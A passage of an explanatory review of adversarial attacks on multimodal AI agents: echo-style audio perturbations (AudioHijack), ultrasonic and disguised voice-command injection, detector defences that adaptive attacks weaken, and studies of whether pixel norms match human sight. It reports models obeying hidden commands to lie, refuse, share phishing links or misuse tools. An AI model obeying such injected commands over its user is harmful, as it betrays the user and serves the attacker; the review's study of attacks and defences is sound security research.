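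| Attacker's goal | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Give a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are for recordings that had already succeeded locally, 50 for each goal, so a new recording would work less often. The Microsoft service and Voxtral-Mini also ran models that the researchers had open versions of. Voxtral-Small was a harder test because it combines Voxtral-Mini's audio encoder with a different and much larger language model. It rarely produced the phishing link, which had to match exactly.

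Image attacks also transfer partially between related models. Chen and colleagues say that transfer between model families is still insufficient, and they report no successful attack on a service that has no related open model. They disclosed the attack to both companies.

### What the quality scores measure

Chen and colleagues judge how well the change is hidden with four automatic measures. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power $P$ of the sound with the power of the difference between the altered and reference recordings, in decibels:

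$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{difference})}$$

A higher signal-to-noise ratio is better, and 20 decibels means that the difference between the original and altered recordings has a tenth of the original sound's amplitude. Mel-cepstral distance compares the overall shape of the two recordings' spectra on a pitch scale modelled on human hearing, and lower is better. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts how listeners would rate a speech recording, from about 1 for bad to 4.5 for excellent. STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) predicts how easily listeners could understand the words, and higher is better.

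The comparison includes two attacks that add noise. One keeps every sample within an infinity-norm limit, and the other has a penalty on the 2-norm but no fixed limit. For speech, the averages were:

| Attack | Reference recording | SNR | Mel-cepstral distance | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, infinity-norm limit | Original | 9.9 dB | 8.4 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Noise, 2-norm penalty | Original | 22.2 dB | 5.6 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
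| AudioHijack | Original with echo added | 29.3 dB | 4.2 | 3.16 | 0.92 |

AudioHijack gets the best score on every measure, but the comparison is uneven because the scores use different reference recordings, as the second column shows. The noise attacks are scored against the original, while AudioHijack is scored against a copy that already has echo, so its scores don't show how much it changes the original. Chen and colleagues disclose this choice and call it fair, but they don't report AudioHijack's scores against the original.

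In *AdvReverb*, attacks measured against untouched speech had an SNR below −4 decibels and a PESQ below 1.90. Measured against speech with ordinary echo, the same attacks had an SNR of 18.7 to 30.3 decibels and a PESQ of 3.11 to 3.82. The low scores came mostly from the echo itself, since speech with ordinary echo scored about as badly against untouched speech. These figures come from attacks on other systems, but AudioHijack alters sound in the same way and would probably show a similar gap.

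Chen and colleagues argue in *AdvReverb* that SNR works for added noise but is misleading for convolution, and simple arithmetic supports them. If a recording gains a single echo at half its amplitude, the difference from the original has a quarter of the original's power. The SNR is then only 6 decibels, although anyone would recognise the result as an echo. Delaying a recording by a few milliseconds is inaudible to someone who hears it alone, but if the delayed waveform is uncorrelated with the original, the difference has twice the original's power and the SNR is −3 decibels. A limit on sample-by-sample differences would therefore rule out changes that no listener would object to.

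Even for added noise, the distortion figure depends on how researchers calculate it. *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* lists five examples whose distortion is −48 to −57 decibels by the standard calculation and −25 to −40 by a stricter one. The researchers found that the stricter calculation matched listeners' judgements better, and that a perturbation's audibility depends on the loudness of the sound it is added to.

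### Did anyone listen?

Chen and colleagues ran no listening test on AudioHijack, and according to their ethics statement, the experiments involved no human subjects. They based the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title on the automatic scores and on pictures of the spectrum. The conference's programme committee listed no concerns in the review it published with the paper. Press coverage made stronger claims than the paper did. Futurism described the audio as completely undetectable to the human ear, and CyberInsider's headline was *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*.

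The closest evidence from people is the listening test in *AdvReverb*. Thirty volunteers heard 96 clips each, through earphones or from a loudspeaker half a metre away. They scored each clip from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be a noisy attack and not a clean recording. The researchers reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where listeners miss as many attacks as they raise false alarms. Pure guessing gives 0.5. If the evidence is equally variable for both kinds of clip, the rate converts to the sensitivity measure $d'$ by

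$$d' = -2z(\text{equal error rate})$$

| Attack | Clips that listeners had to tell it from | Equal error rate | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, infinity-norm limit | Untouched originals | 0.07 | 3.0 |
| Noise, 2-norm penalty | Untouched originals | 0.06 | 3.1 |
| Echo | Ordinary echo | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| Echo, adapted to survive a filter on inaudible sound | Ordinary echo | 0.22 | 1.5 |

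Listeners easily identified the noise attacks. They had much more trouble with the echo attacks but still did better than chance, even though both kinds of clip contained echo. A $d'$ of 0.7 is a little under one just-noticeable difference, and 1.5 is well over it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack is difficult to distinguish from natural reverberation. That is reasonable for the basic version but somewhat overstated for the adapted one.

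The volunteers knew that some clips were attacks, which made the test stricter than everyday listening. But it was also more lenient, because a recording with echo didn't stand out among others with echo. In everyday listening, someone might well wonder why a studio interview sounded as if it had been recorded in a hallway. In the ten-minute clips, the optimisation altered only 15 seconds, so the room might seem to change partway through unless the attacker added ordinary echo to the rest.

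The AudioHijack paper states that the altered recording must be perceptually indistinguishable from the harmless one. Its method doesn't aim for that, since anyone who compares an echoey recording with a dry original can usually hear the difference. *AdvReverb* describes the goal more accurately by allowing people to hear the change as long as they take it for natural sound (the "unnoticed" standard). The evidence makes it plausible that AudioHijack meets this standard, especially in music or in recordings that already have echo, but nobody has tested whether it does. *Hearing Without Noticing?*, a later attack on speech recognisers, also aims to go unnoticed rather than to make the smallest possible change.

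The attack almost certainly meets the "not understood" standard, because the altered sound contains no hidden words for a listener to recognize. Some effects may be easier to notice than the sound. A user who asks for a transcript and gets a refusal will see that something has gone wrong, but a tool call may leave no trace in the conversation.

### Defences

Chen and colleagues tried several defences that don't depend on a person hearing the attack. Adding a warning and examples of injected replies to the model's prompt lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most of the attacker's goals. Asking the model to check its own reply against the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. This check almost never caught attacks that made the model wrongly refuse a request or claim to hear nothing, because neither reply looks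 malicious.

Another group of defences relies on the fragility of adversarial examples. In one, the researchers hid some of the audio tokens from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. This detector's area under the curve, the probability that it gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless recording, was 0.71 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors that distorted the sound itself, for example by resampling or filtering, scored below 0.6, perhaps because these distortions leave most of the echo in place.

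AudioHijack works by drawing the model's attention to the recording, and the best detector relied on this. Chen and colleagues subtracted the model's attention to the user's request from its attention to the recording in every layer and head. A simple classifier trained on these differences caught 93% of attacks (its recall), and 98% of its alarms were correct (its precision).

They then gave the attacker knowledge of the detector. Lowering the attention floor $\kappa$ reduced the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points, while the detector's recall fell from 93% to 69% and its precision from 98% to 90%. The researchers didn't test an attack optimised directly against the classifier's score, so recall could fall further. Precision would also be far lower in ordinary use. If half the test recordings were attacks, the original recall and precision imply false alarms on about 2%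 of harmless recordings. At that rate, if one in every 1,000 recordings were an attack, only about 5% of alarms would be real.

*AdvReverb* reports the same problem with a detector that adds echo and noise to a recording and checks whether the system's output changes. The detector's area under the curve fell from 0.91–0.95 against the ordinary attack to 0.55–0.73 against one optimised to withstand the added echo and noise.

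Filtering out sounds that people cannot hear would not reliably stop this kind of attack either, because the echo is audible. The adapted version of *AdvReverb* still succeeded more than 80% of the time against such a filter, even at settings that badly damaged the systems' normal performance.

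## Spoken commands that people nearby do not hear or understand

AudioHijack works only if the attacker can alter a recording in advance and has the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. But a voice assistant's microphone picks up sound from the whole room, so a stranger with a loudspeaker can give it a command directly. The difficulty is that the user is usually close enough to hear the command too. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who play the command while the user is talking, so that the agent receives both voices in one recording.

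This is a black-box attack, and the attacker does not control what the user says. The injected sound carries real words, so the attacker doesn't have to optimise a perturbation against any model. The agent must recognise the words without people nearby hearing or understanding them.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made voice commands inaudible by shifting them above 20 kilohertz (kHz), roughly the upper limit of human hearing. Phones filter out such frequencies before they digitise sound, but the filter comes after the microphone, which has by then recreated the command at audible frequencies that the filter lets through.

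The attacker starts with a voice signal $m(t)$ and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier wave, with frequency $f_c$:

$$s_{\text{in}}(t) = \big(1 + m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

This sound has no energy in the audible range if $f_c$ is high enough. An ideal microphone would produce a voltage proportional to it. Real microphones also respond slightly to its square:

$$s_{\text{out}}(t) = A\,s_{\text{in}}(t) + B\,s_{\text{in}}(t)^2$$

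Since $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2\theta)$, the squared part equals

$$\frac{B}{2}\big(1 + m(t)\big)^2\big(1 + \cos(4\pi f_c t)\big)$$

The phone's filter removes everything that still oscillates at ultrasonic frequencies, including the whole of the first term, $A\,s_{\text{in}}$. What remains is

$$\frac{B}{2} + B\,m(t) + \frac{B}{2}\,m(t)^2$$

The constant makes no sound, $B\,m(t)$ is the original voice, and the last part is distortion. If $m$ is a pure tone that swings between −1 and 1, the distortion adds a tone at twice the frequency and a quarter of the amplitude, so speech remains quite recognisable.

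For example, a 2 kHz tone on a 40 kHz carrier wave consists of three inaudible sounds, at 38, 40 and 42 kHz. Squaring their sum creates new tones at the differences between them, 2 kHz and 4 kHz.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 16 device models and seven speech recognisers, and it worked on nearly all of them. They used it to start a video call on an iPhone and change the destination in an Audi's navigation system. The range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres, depending mostly on the microphone hardware. In street noise, an Apple Watch recognised a command to turn on airplane mode only 30% of the time, compared with 100% in an office.

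Other researchers achieved a longer range. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports 100% success on an Android phone at 3 metres. A survey, *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), describes an array of speakers that worked at up to 7.6 metres. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sends ultrasound through solid surfaces to get past obstacles.

People cannot hear ultrasound even at high sound pressure, so a signal's amplitude is a poor guide to whether they perceive it. Zhang and colleagues measured 125 decibels at 10 centimetres from their ultrasonic speaker, roughly a thousand times the sound pressure of ordinary conversation. Any amplitude limit strict enough to keep audible sounds quiet would rule out this attack.

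A 20 kHz cut-off also only approximates the limit of human hearing. The researchers avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them. When they used a smartphone as the transmitter, some sound leaked below 20 kHz and sounded like crickets.

### Three ways to hide a command behind the user's voice

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, includes both ultrasound and methods that leave the command audible. It contains 2,160 attack recordings made with ten methods. The table groups the methods into the researchers' three classes and gives the average attack success rate on 11 models.

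| Class | Method | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | Ultrasonic carrier wave (DolphinAttack) | 81.55% |
| | High-frequency sound | 70.55% |
| Audible but hard to make out | Pulses | 75.50% |
| | Noise-like texture | 48.95% |
| | Scrambled spectrum | 32.95% |
| | Inverted spectrum | 7.59% |
| | Whisper | 5.77% |
| Audible but not understood | Foreign language | 72.36% |
| | Dialect | 56.18% |
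| | Changed speed | 42.32% |

Commands that are hard to make out have lost the acoustic detail that listeners need to recognise words. Spectral inversion, for example, swaps high and low frequencies by multiplying the speech by a steady tone and keeping only the lower of the two resulting copies. With a 4 kHz tone, the part of the voice at 500 Hz moves to 3,500 Hz and vice versa. Such a distortion helps the attacker only if it impairs people's recognition of the command more than the model's. Inverted and whispered commands mostly failed on the models as well.

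People nearby may clearly hear a command in a foreign language without understanding it. A single bystander who speaks the language is enough to expose the command.

All the commands had to compete with the user's speech. The agent receives

$$y(t) = x_b(t) + \lambda\,\text{Boost}\big(x_{adv}(t)\big)$$

where $x_b$ is the user's voice, $x_{adv}$ the disguised command and $\lambda$ its level. The boost evens out loud and soft passages so that quiet syllables survive the overlap. Liu and colleagues reasoned that the less intelligible a command is to people, the louder the attacker can afford to play it. They also shortened commands to fit into the time the user was speaking, and began each one with a phrase that made it look like the next step of the agent's work. The choice of phrase mattered a good deal, with average success ranging from 19.72% to 60.79%.

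The 11-model test used a simulated environment with more than 50 harmless stand-ins for tools such as payments and alarm settings. A language model judged whether each agent had followed the attacker, based on the agent's replies and tool calls. The voices were synthetic, and the models received them as sound files. A model cannot square an incoming sound wave as a microphone does, so the 81.55% for ultrasound is presumably how often models obeyed speech that a microphone, or a simulation of one, had already recovered. That is close to a measure of how often they obey a second, fairly clear voice, and it is weak evidence of how reliably ultrasound gets into a phone.

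In tests with real loudspeakers, average success at half a metre fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. Inaudible attacks weakened most with distance. Foreign-language commands weakened less, succeeding in 10 of 12 individual cases at 2 to 5 metres on three further models, though that is too few cases to estimate a rate.

### Are better listeners easier to attack?

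Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected command in 69.10% of trials, more than any other model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 26.95%. Liu and colleagues call this a capability paradox and suggest that better audio perception makes a model more sensitive to hidden commands. But Flash-Lite also carried out only 42% of ordinary commands without an attack, so it would miss many injected commands too.

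Dividing each model's attack success by its success on ordinary commands gives only a rough correction, because the two sets of commands were different.

| Model | Ordinary commands | Attack success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 69.10% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 45.10% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 83.0% | 49.60% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 50.50% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 26.95% | 0.64 |

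Most of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite disappears. Flash-Lite's low score is thus mainly due to its limited ability, and there is little sign that it resists attacks. Across all 11 models, ordinary success and attack success correlate at 0.79, or 0.63 without Flash-Lite.

Qwen3-Omni-Flash complicates the paradox. It handled ordinary commands as well as Gemini 3 Pro did, yet attacks on it succeeded 24 percentage points less often. The difference was smallest for ultrasound (92% for Gemini against 81.5% for Qwen) and much larger for commands at altered speed (78.5% against 30.5%) or with a scrambled spectrum (66% against 26.5%). Gemini 3 Pro may be more vulnerable because it is better at recovering distorted speech, or because it is more willing to act on words it only partly recognises. Asking each model to transcribe the hidden command, separately from testing whether it obeys,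 would help to tell these explanations apart.

Research on other kinds of agent also suggests that capability makes an attack more useful to the attacker but does not determine how often a model obeys the wrong person. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of text injections, found that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses a large public competition to attack agents, found that robustness did not reliably rise with capability and that it varied widely among models of similar ability. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) compared two recent models controlling robot arms and found that the more capable one completed harmful tasks more often, 91.43% of the time against 80.00%.

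The attacks usually interfered with the user's own request. On average, the models completed 76% of ordinary requests without an attack and 25% during one. This can make an attack harder to conceal, because someone who asks for the weather and gets no forecast may become suspicious even if they heard nothing. Gemini 3 Pro was again an exception. It completed the user's request in 41% of attacked trials and the attacker's in 69%, so it must have done both in at least 10%.

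### What 20 volunteers noticed and understood

Liu and colleagues then tested whether people notice the attacks, which few of the studies on hidden instructions have done. They attacked a phone with the Doubao assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. According to *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026), the assistant can carry out tasks across several apps by simulating screen taps. ByteDance released a preview in December 2025 and the consumer version in September 2026, two months after the study appeared.

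The participants were 20 volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 40. All had passed a hearing test. Each asked the phone to check the weather and plan a route while an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker played a hidden command. Neither the participants nor the people running the sessions knew when an attack would happen or what form it would take. Each person did ten trials for each of the three classes, for a total of 600 judgements. The sessions took place indoors and outdoors.

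The researchers measured how often the agent picked up the command, how often it carried it out, how often participants noticed anything unusual (awareness), and how often they understood what the command meant (comprehension).

- For inaudible commands, awareness and comprehension were both low, and the phone carried out about 60% of the commands.
- Commands that were hard to make out often succeeded, but awareness was high because the distortion produced abrupt, noticeable sounds.
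- With dialects and similar disguises, participants often noticed a voice but did not understand what it wanted.

The 600 judgements came from only 20 people, and one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 600 independent judgements would. If people differ mainly in whether they can hear the ultrasound at all, then even if none of the 20 had ever noticed it, up to 14% of the population could still be able to hear it, at the 95% confidence level. Treating the 200 ultrasound judgements as independent would lower that limit to 1.5%. The group also had no children or teenagers, who hear high frequencies best, and staff of a security laboratory may be more alert to odd sounds than most phone users.

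A larger gap in the design is the lack of attack-free trials. Twenty people with ten trials in each of three attack classes account for all 600 judgements. Without attack-free trials, nobody can measure a false-alarm rate or calculate $d'$. Some of the high awareness of distorted commands may have come from people who would have reported something odd even without an attack. Repetition also gave participants plenty of reason to listen for attacks by the thirtieth trial, whereas a real victim would have none.

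Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) included the missing comparison in *Sirens' Whisper*. They used ordinary loudspeakers to play hidden commands at frequencies around 20 kHz and gave 32 people an ABX test. Each participant heard two labelled samples of background sound, one with a command and one without, and then said which of them a third sample matched. Accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 52.5% across five settings, and guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that these listeners could not tell the two apart. However, they were aged 21 to 63, so the test did not cover children, and part of the signal was in the range that Zhang and colleagues had avoided because children can hear it.

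An ABX test measures what people can detect when they concentrate on a sound, whereas the Doubao study measured what they notice while using a phone. These can differ widely. In *Are They Calling My Name?*, listeners told to ignore one of two stories reported a median of only 30% to 40% of the times that story mentioned their name. A review, *The dual system model of distraction*, describes an experiment in which people counted the drum beats in a piece of music. Only one of the non-musicians who were counting noticed an out-of-place electric guitar solo, while more than half of those who were just listening mentioned it.

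If audibility is the only test, every command above the hearing threshold counts as exposed. Awareness and comprehension can be measured separately. Both depend on loudness and the listener's attention, and comprehension also depends on the languages the listener knows. A listener can hear a foreign-language command clearly and understand none of it, so a command can meet the "not understood" standard without meeting the "unnoticed" standard. The Doubao study is one of the few to measure both for the same attacks.

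An attacker cares how often a command succeeds without anyone noticing, which can't be calculated from the average success and detection rates alone. If a phone obeyed 60% of commands and people noticed 20%, then anywhere from 40% to 60% of the commands could have worked unnoticed. The share would be near 40% if the sounds that were clearest to the phone were also the most noticeable to people. Studies could determine the exact share by reporting both outcomes together for each trial.

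### Checking who is speaking

The defence that Liu and colleagues propose, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), contains no model of human hearing. It looks for a second speaker and blocks the request if that person seems to be giving a command. It needs no stored sample of the user's voice and works in three steps:

1. A neural network separates the recording into a dominant track, $\hat{x}_b$, assumed to be the user, and a secondary track, $\hat{x}_{adv}$. The check continues only if the secondary track is loud enough relative to the dominant one.
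2. Another network turns each track into a vector, $e_b$ or $e_{adv}$, that captures the character of the voice. The software compares their directions:

$$S = \frac{e_b \cdot e_{adv}}{\|e_b\|\,\|e_{adv}\|}$$

A low $S$ suggests that two different people are speaking. The cut-off varies with the relative loudness of the tracks, because faint speech gives a less reliable vector.

3. A speech recogniser transcribes the secondary track and discards laughter, interjections and very short fragments.

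The defence blocks the request only if a second track is loud enough, is in a different voice and contains meaningful words. It reduced the average success rate of the ten attacks from 49% to 14%. The rate fell from 70.55% to 2.32% for high-frequency attacks, from 72.36% to 29.00% for foreign-language attacks, and from 81.55% to 33.95% for DolphinAttack, which uses ultrasonic commands.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the results of Liu and colleagues, who report detection rates above 80% for several attacks and name DolphinAttack among those that CADV detects especially well. If the defence had blocked 80% of the commands, at most 20% could have succeeded. The two tests may have used different recordings.

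Two defences that only added warnings or reminders to the model's prompt did less well in a comparison on one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash. They take effect after the two voices have merged in the model's input.

False alarms depend almost entirely on whether other people are talking. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless commands with each of six background recordings:

| Background | Harmless commands blocked |
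|---|---|
| Station | 0% |
| Street traffic | 0.5% |
| Bus | 1.0% |
| Park | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 14.0% |
| Office meeting | 35.0% |

In a meeting, the defence would interrupt roughly one request in three. These interruptions are inherent in the method, because a colleague saying "send it to Anna" across the table is also a second voice speaking meaningful words. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm the request instead of blocking it, though they concede this makes the agent less convenient to use.

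A microphone that ignored ultrasound, as Zhang and colleagues recommended in 2017, would stop ultrasonic commands without this drawback, but not whispered or foreign-language ones. Comparing the speaker's voice with the user's could in principle stop both kinds, provided that the attacker sounds different from the user. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a replayed recording or a good clone of the user's voice could defeat this check, and they leave such adapted attacks to future work. Zhang and colleagues had already activated Siri with a wake phrase spliced together from other words, spoken in the voice it had learned to recognise.

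## An experiment on whether pixel norms match human sight

In the Doubao study, participants reported what they noticed during an attack. Most research on image attacks instead limits the norm of the pixel changes and assumes that people will miss any change within that limit. Sen and colleagues found in a survey that researchers seldom check this assumption. They tested it in 2019 by having people strengthen changes to a picture until the changes were just visible.

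### A prediction shared by every norm

Their central hypothesis is that a single norm, with some exponent $p^*$, matches human sight for every picture. Each picture $x_0$ may have its own threshold $r(x_0)$. For an observer with median perception, an altered version $x$ looks the same as $x_0$ if

$$\|x - x_0\|_{p^*} < r(x_0)$$

and looks different once the norm reaches the threshold. All the just-noticeable versions of a picture must then be equally far from it. Researchers can check this for one norm at a time without knowing $r$, but $p$ can be any number from zero upwards, so they could never finish.

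Sen and colleagues got around this with changes for which the choice of $p$ makes no difference. They moved $s$ colour values by exactly $a$ levels each and left the rest alone. Dark values went up and light ones went down, so none left the range from 0 to 255. The norm of such a change is

$$\|x - x_0\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{s} a^p\Big)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Suppose two changes affect the same number of values in different places, and people just notice them at strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$. The hypothesis requires

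$$a_1 s^{1/p^*} = r(x_0) = a_2 s^{1/p^*}, \quad \text{so} \quad a_1 = a_2$$

If people notice one change at a lower strength than the other, every norm with $p$ above zero fails to match human sight, including the infinity-norm, which here equals $a$. The 0-norm needs a separate argument because it counts only how many values changed. If it matched human sight, the strength of a change would not affect whether people notice it.

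The formula also predicts that spreading a change over more values should never make it harder to see.

### Ten ways to change a picture

The researchers used pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. Eight of the ten directions of change followed the equal-step design and affected 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 colour values, either in red alone or in all three colours. The altered pixels formed a central rectangle, scattered dots or a patch around the animal's eyes. The other two directions were attacks on the image classifier Inception V3, one made with projected gradient descent and the other with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step.

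Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants used arrow keys to strengthen or weaken the change to a picture, and submitted the picture when the difference was just noticeable. In the equal-step trials, they could give up if they saw no difference at 128 levels. The researchers also ran four trials to check attention, in which heavy noise appeared at step 20. They kept only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of that point in all four.

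### Equal norms, unequal visibility

On the panda, the median 1-norm at the just-noticeable difference was 1,068,581 for the fast gradient sign noise and 8,928 for dots scattered over 96 pixels. The noise changed nearly every value by about 4 levels, while the dots changed 288 values by 31 levels each. Although both changes were only just visible, the noise was about 120 times as large as the dots by the 1-norm, and the dots were nearly eight times as large as the noise by the infinity-norm.

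The 2-norm did no better. On the macaw, its median was 1,049 for the projected gradient descent noise and 4,402 for an equal-step change to the whole picture. These correspond to typical changes of about 2 and 8.5 levels per value. People probably noticed the noise sooner because it adds texture, while the equal-step change mostly lowers the contrast.

The decisive comparisons are between changes that affect the same number of values.

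| Picture | What changed | Values changed | Median strength when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red in scattered pixels | 288 | 62 levels |
| Cat | Red in pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 levels |
| Panda | Red in scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 levels |
| Panda | All three colours in scattered pixels | 288 | 31 levels |
| Panda | All colours in a central square | 30,603 | 6 levels |
| Panda | All colours in the whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 levels |

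The hypothesis requires equal strengths within the first pair of rows and within the second. Both differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running nine tests, so the hypothesis fails for every choice of $p$. People tend to look at eyes, and changing all three colours of a pixel alters its brightness more than changing red alone.

The last two rows contradict the other prediction, because people noticed the square sooner than a change to nearly nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's outline stood out against the black-and-white panda. A norm adds up changes regardless of where they are, so it doesn't measure whether they form an edge.

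### Other measures, and why the 3-norm came closest

Sen and colleagues also tried three measures that aren't pixel norms. The first, earth mover's distance, measures the work needed to turn the tally of one picture's pixel values into the other's. The second was 1 minus the structural similarity index, so that larger numbers mean a bigger difference. The third compared the pictures' deep embeddings, the 2,048 numbers that Inception V3 computes in its last hidden layer.

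In a later paper on the same experiment, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, summarised each measure $d$ with a single ratio:

$$\kappa(d) = \frac{\max_v\, d(x_0 + a_v v,\, x_0)}{\min_v\, d(x_0 + a_v v,\, x_0)}$$

$v$ is a direction of change, and $a_v$ is the strength at which people notice it. A measure that matched human sight would give the same distance in every direction, and so a ratio of 1. The table uses median distances and leaves out trials in which participants gave up.

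| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| 2-norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Infinity-norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − structural similarity | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Deep embedding, 2-norm | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The 2019 paper instead compared the norms by how much each distance varied across all participants and directions. The 3-norm varied least. By the ratio, the 3-norm is best on the macaw and the cat, but the infinity-norm is slightly better on the panda.

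The results for the cat show why an intermediate exponent does fairly well. Enlarging a central rectangle from 96 pixels to 10,201 lowered the median threshold from 35 levels to 12, a factor of 2.9. The infinity-norm predicts no drop, the 2-norm predicts a drop by a factor of about 10, and the 3-norm predicts a factor of 4.7. People combine faint signals over an area, but less completely than the 2-norm predicts.

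Deep embeddings did poorly partly because the researchers measured distance inside Inception V3, the same network that the attack noise was optimised to disturb. On the macaw image, the median distance at which people noticed the change was 13.6 for projected gradient descent and 1.8 for scattered red dots. The result doesn't rule out other network-based distances, such as LPIPS, which is fitted to people's judgements of similarity and was not tested.

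### Participants who knew to look

Unlike an agent's user, the participants knew that each key press altered the picture and could return to the original at any time. The experiment therefore measures something close to the "indistinguishable" standard, and its thresholds are probably too low for the "unnoticed" one. Participants detected noise on the panda at 4 levels, but someone scrolling through a feed might not notice it at 10 or 15.

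However, the case against norms depends only on the thresholds differing between changes of equal norm, not on their exact values. There is little reason to expect those differences to vanish when people aren't searching for changes. Where a change appears may matter even more to someone who only glances at the picture. The experiment didn't test casual viewing, so these are inferences.

Participants also decided for themselves when they were sure enough to submit, so their thresholds reflect caution as well as sensitivity. A generally cautious person would have higher thresholds in every direction, so this is unlikely to explain why the threshold was lower for changes to the eyes than for scattered dots. It is a bigger problem for changes to a single colour value, where participants gave up in about half of the trials. Some who reported seeing the change may have been guessing, and the experiment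 couldn't detect this because every trial altered the picture.

Sen and colleagues (2020) list their use of only three pictures as a limitation. Participants also used their own computers and tablets, so screen brightness and viewing distance varied.

### Can a low enough limit guarantee invisibility?

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argued that keeping the norm of a change within the usual limits is neither sufficient nor necessary for the change to be invisible.

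Images don't need to be close in pixel norm to look alike. Two thumbnails that had been slightly rotated or shifted still looked much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each had changed, at least one of them by 87% of the full range.

In the test of sufficiency, 399 people named what they saw in small images. Some saw the originals, some saw versions altered by ordinary attacks on a neural network, and others saw versions altered within similar limits but designed to mislead people as well.

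| Images and limit | Originals | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, about 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Small photographs, 2-norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Small photographs, infinity-norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are shares of correct answers. An infinity-norm of 0.1 is about 25 levels, the limit that Aichberger and colleagues used for their malicious image patches. The photographs in this study were only 32 pixels square, so noise of that size could obscure the object much more easily than in a screenshot. Sharif and colleagues add that they have shown only that the limits allow visible attacks, not that earlier attacks were visible.

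Defenders of norms can reply that the limit was too generous, and Sharif and colleagues concede that lower thresholds might be sufficient, although attacks might then stop working. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, people noticed the fast gradient sign noise on the panda at 4 levels, so a safe limit for that image would have to be lower. The large grey letters in the earlier worked example were readable at 5 levels. A researcher could make a fairly strong case that viewers would miss a change of 2 levels, but the image hijacks of Bailey and colleagues never worked at that limit.

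The reply helps attack researchers more than defenders. To claim that an attack is hidden, a researcher needs a limit no higher than the lowest threshold in any direction, so that every change within it is invisible. A defence claimed to cover all hidden attacks must include every invisible change, so its limit must be at least as high as the highest threshold. The ratio $\kappa$ measures the gap between these two limits. On the panda, people noticed the attack noise at about 4 levels and scattered red dots at 57.5, so the defender's limit would have to be about 14 times the attacker's. The true gap may be larger, because only ten directions were tested.

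As an example of an attack in that gap, Sen and colleagues changed a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels in the centre of the cat picture. Inception V3 classified the animal as a lynx once the change reached 20 levels. The median participant didn't notice the change until it reached 35 levels, though some may have noticed it at 20. A defence built for the conventional limit of 8 levels offers no guarantee against this attack.

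### Small perturbations can influence people without fooling them

A perturbation may still have some effect on human perception even when the limit on its size is very low. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by high-contrast patterns to mask them. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

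The researchers optimised the perturbations on ten neural networks, each with an added layer that imitated the blur of peripheral vision. The perturbations caused more wrong answers than the same noise turned upside down, which shows that the effect wasn't due only to the amount of noise. In another condition, the picture showed neither of the two options. For example, when the picture was an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", people chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance.

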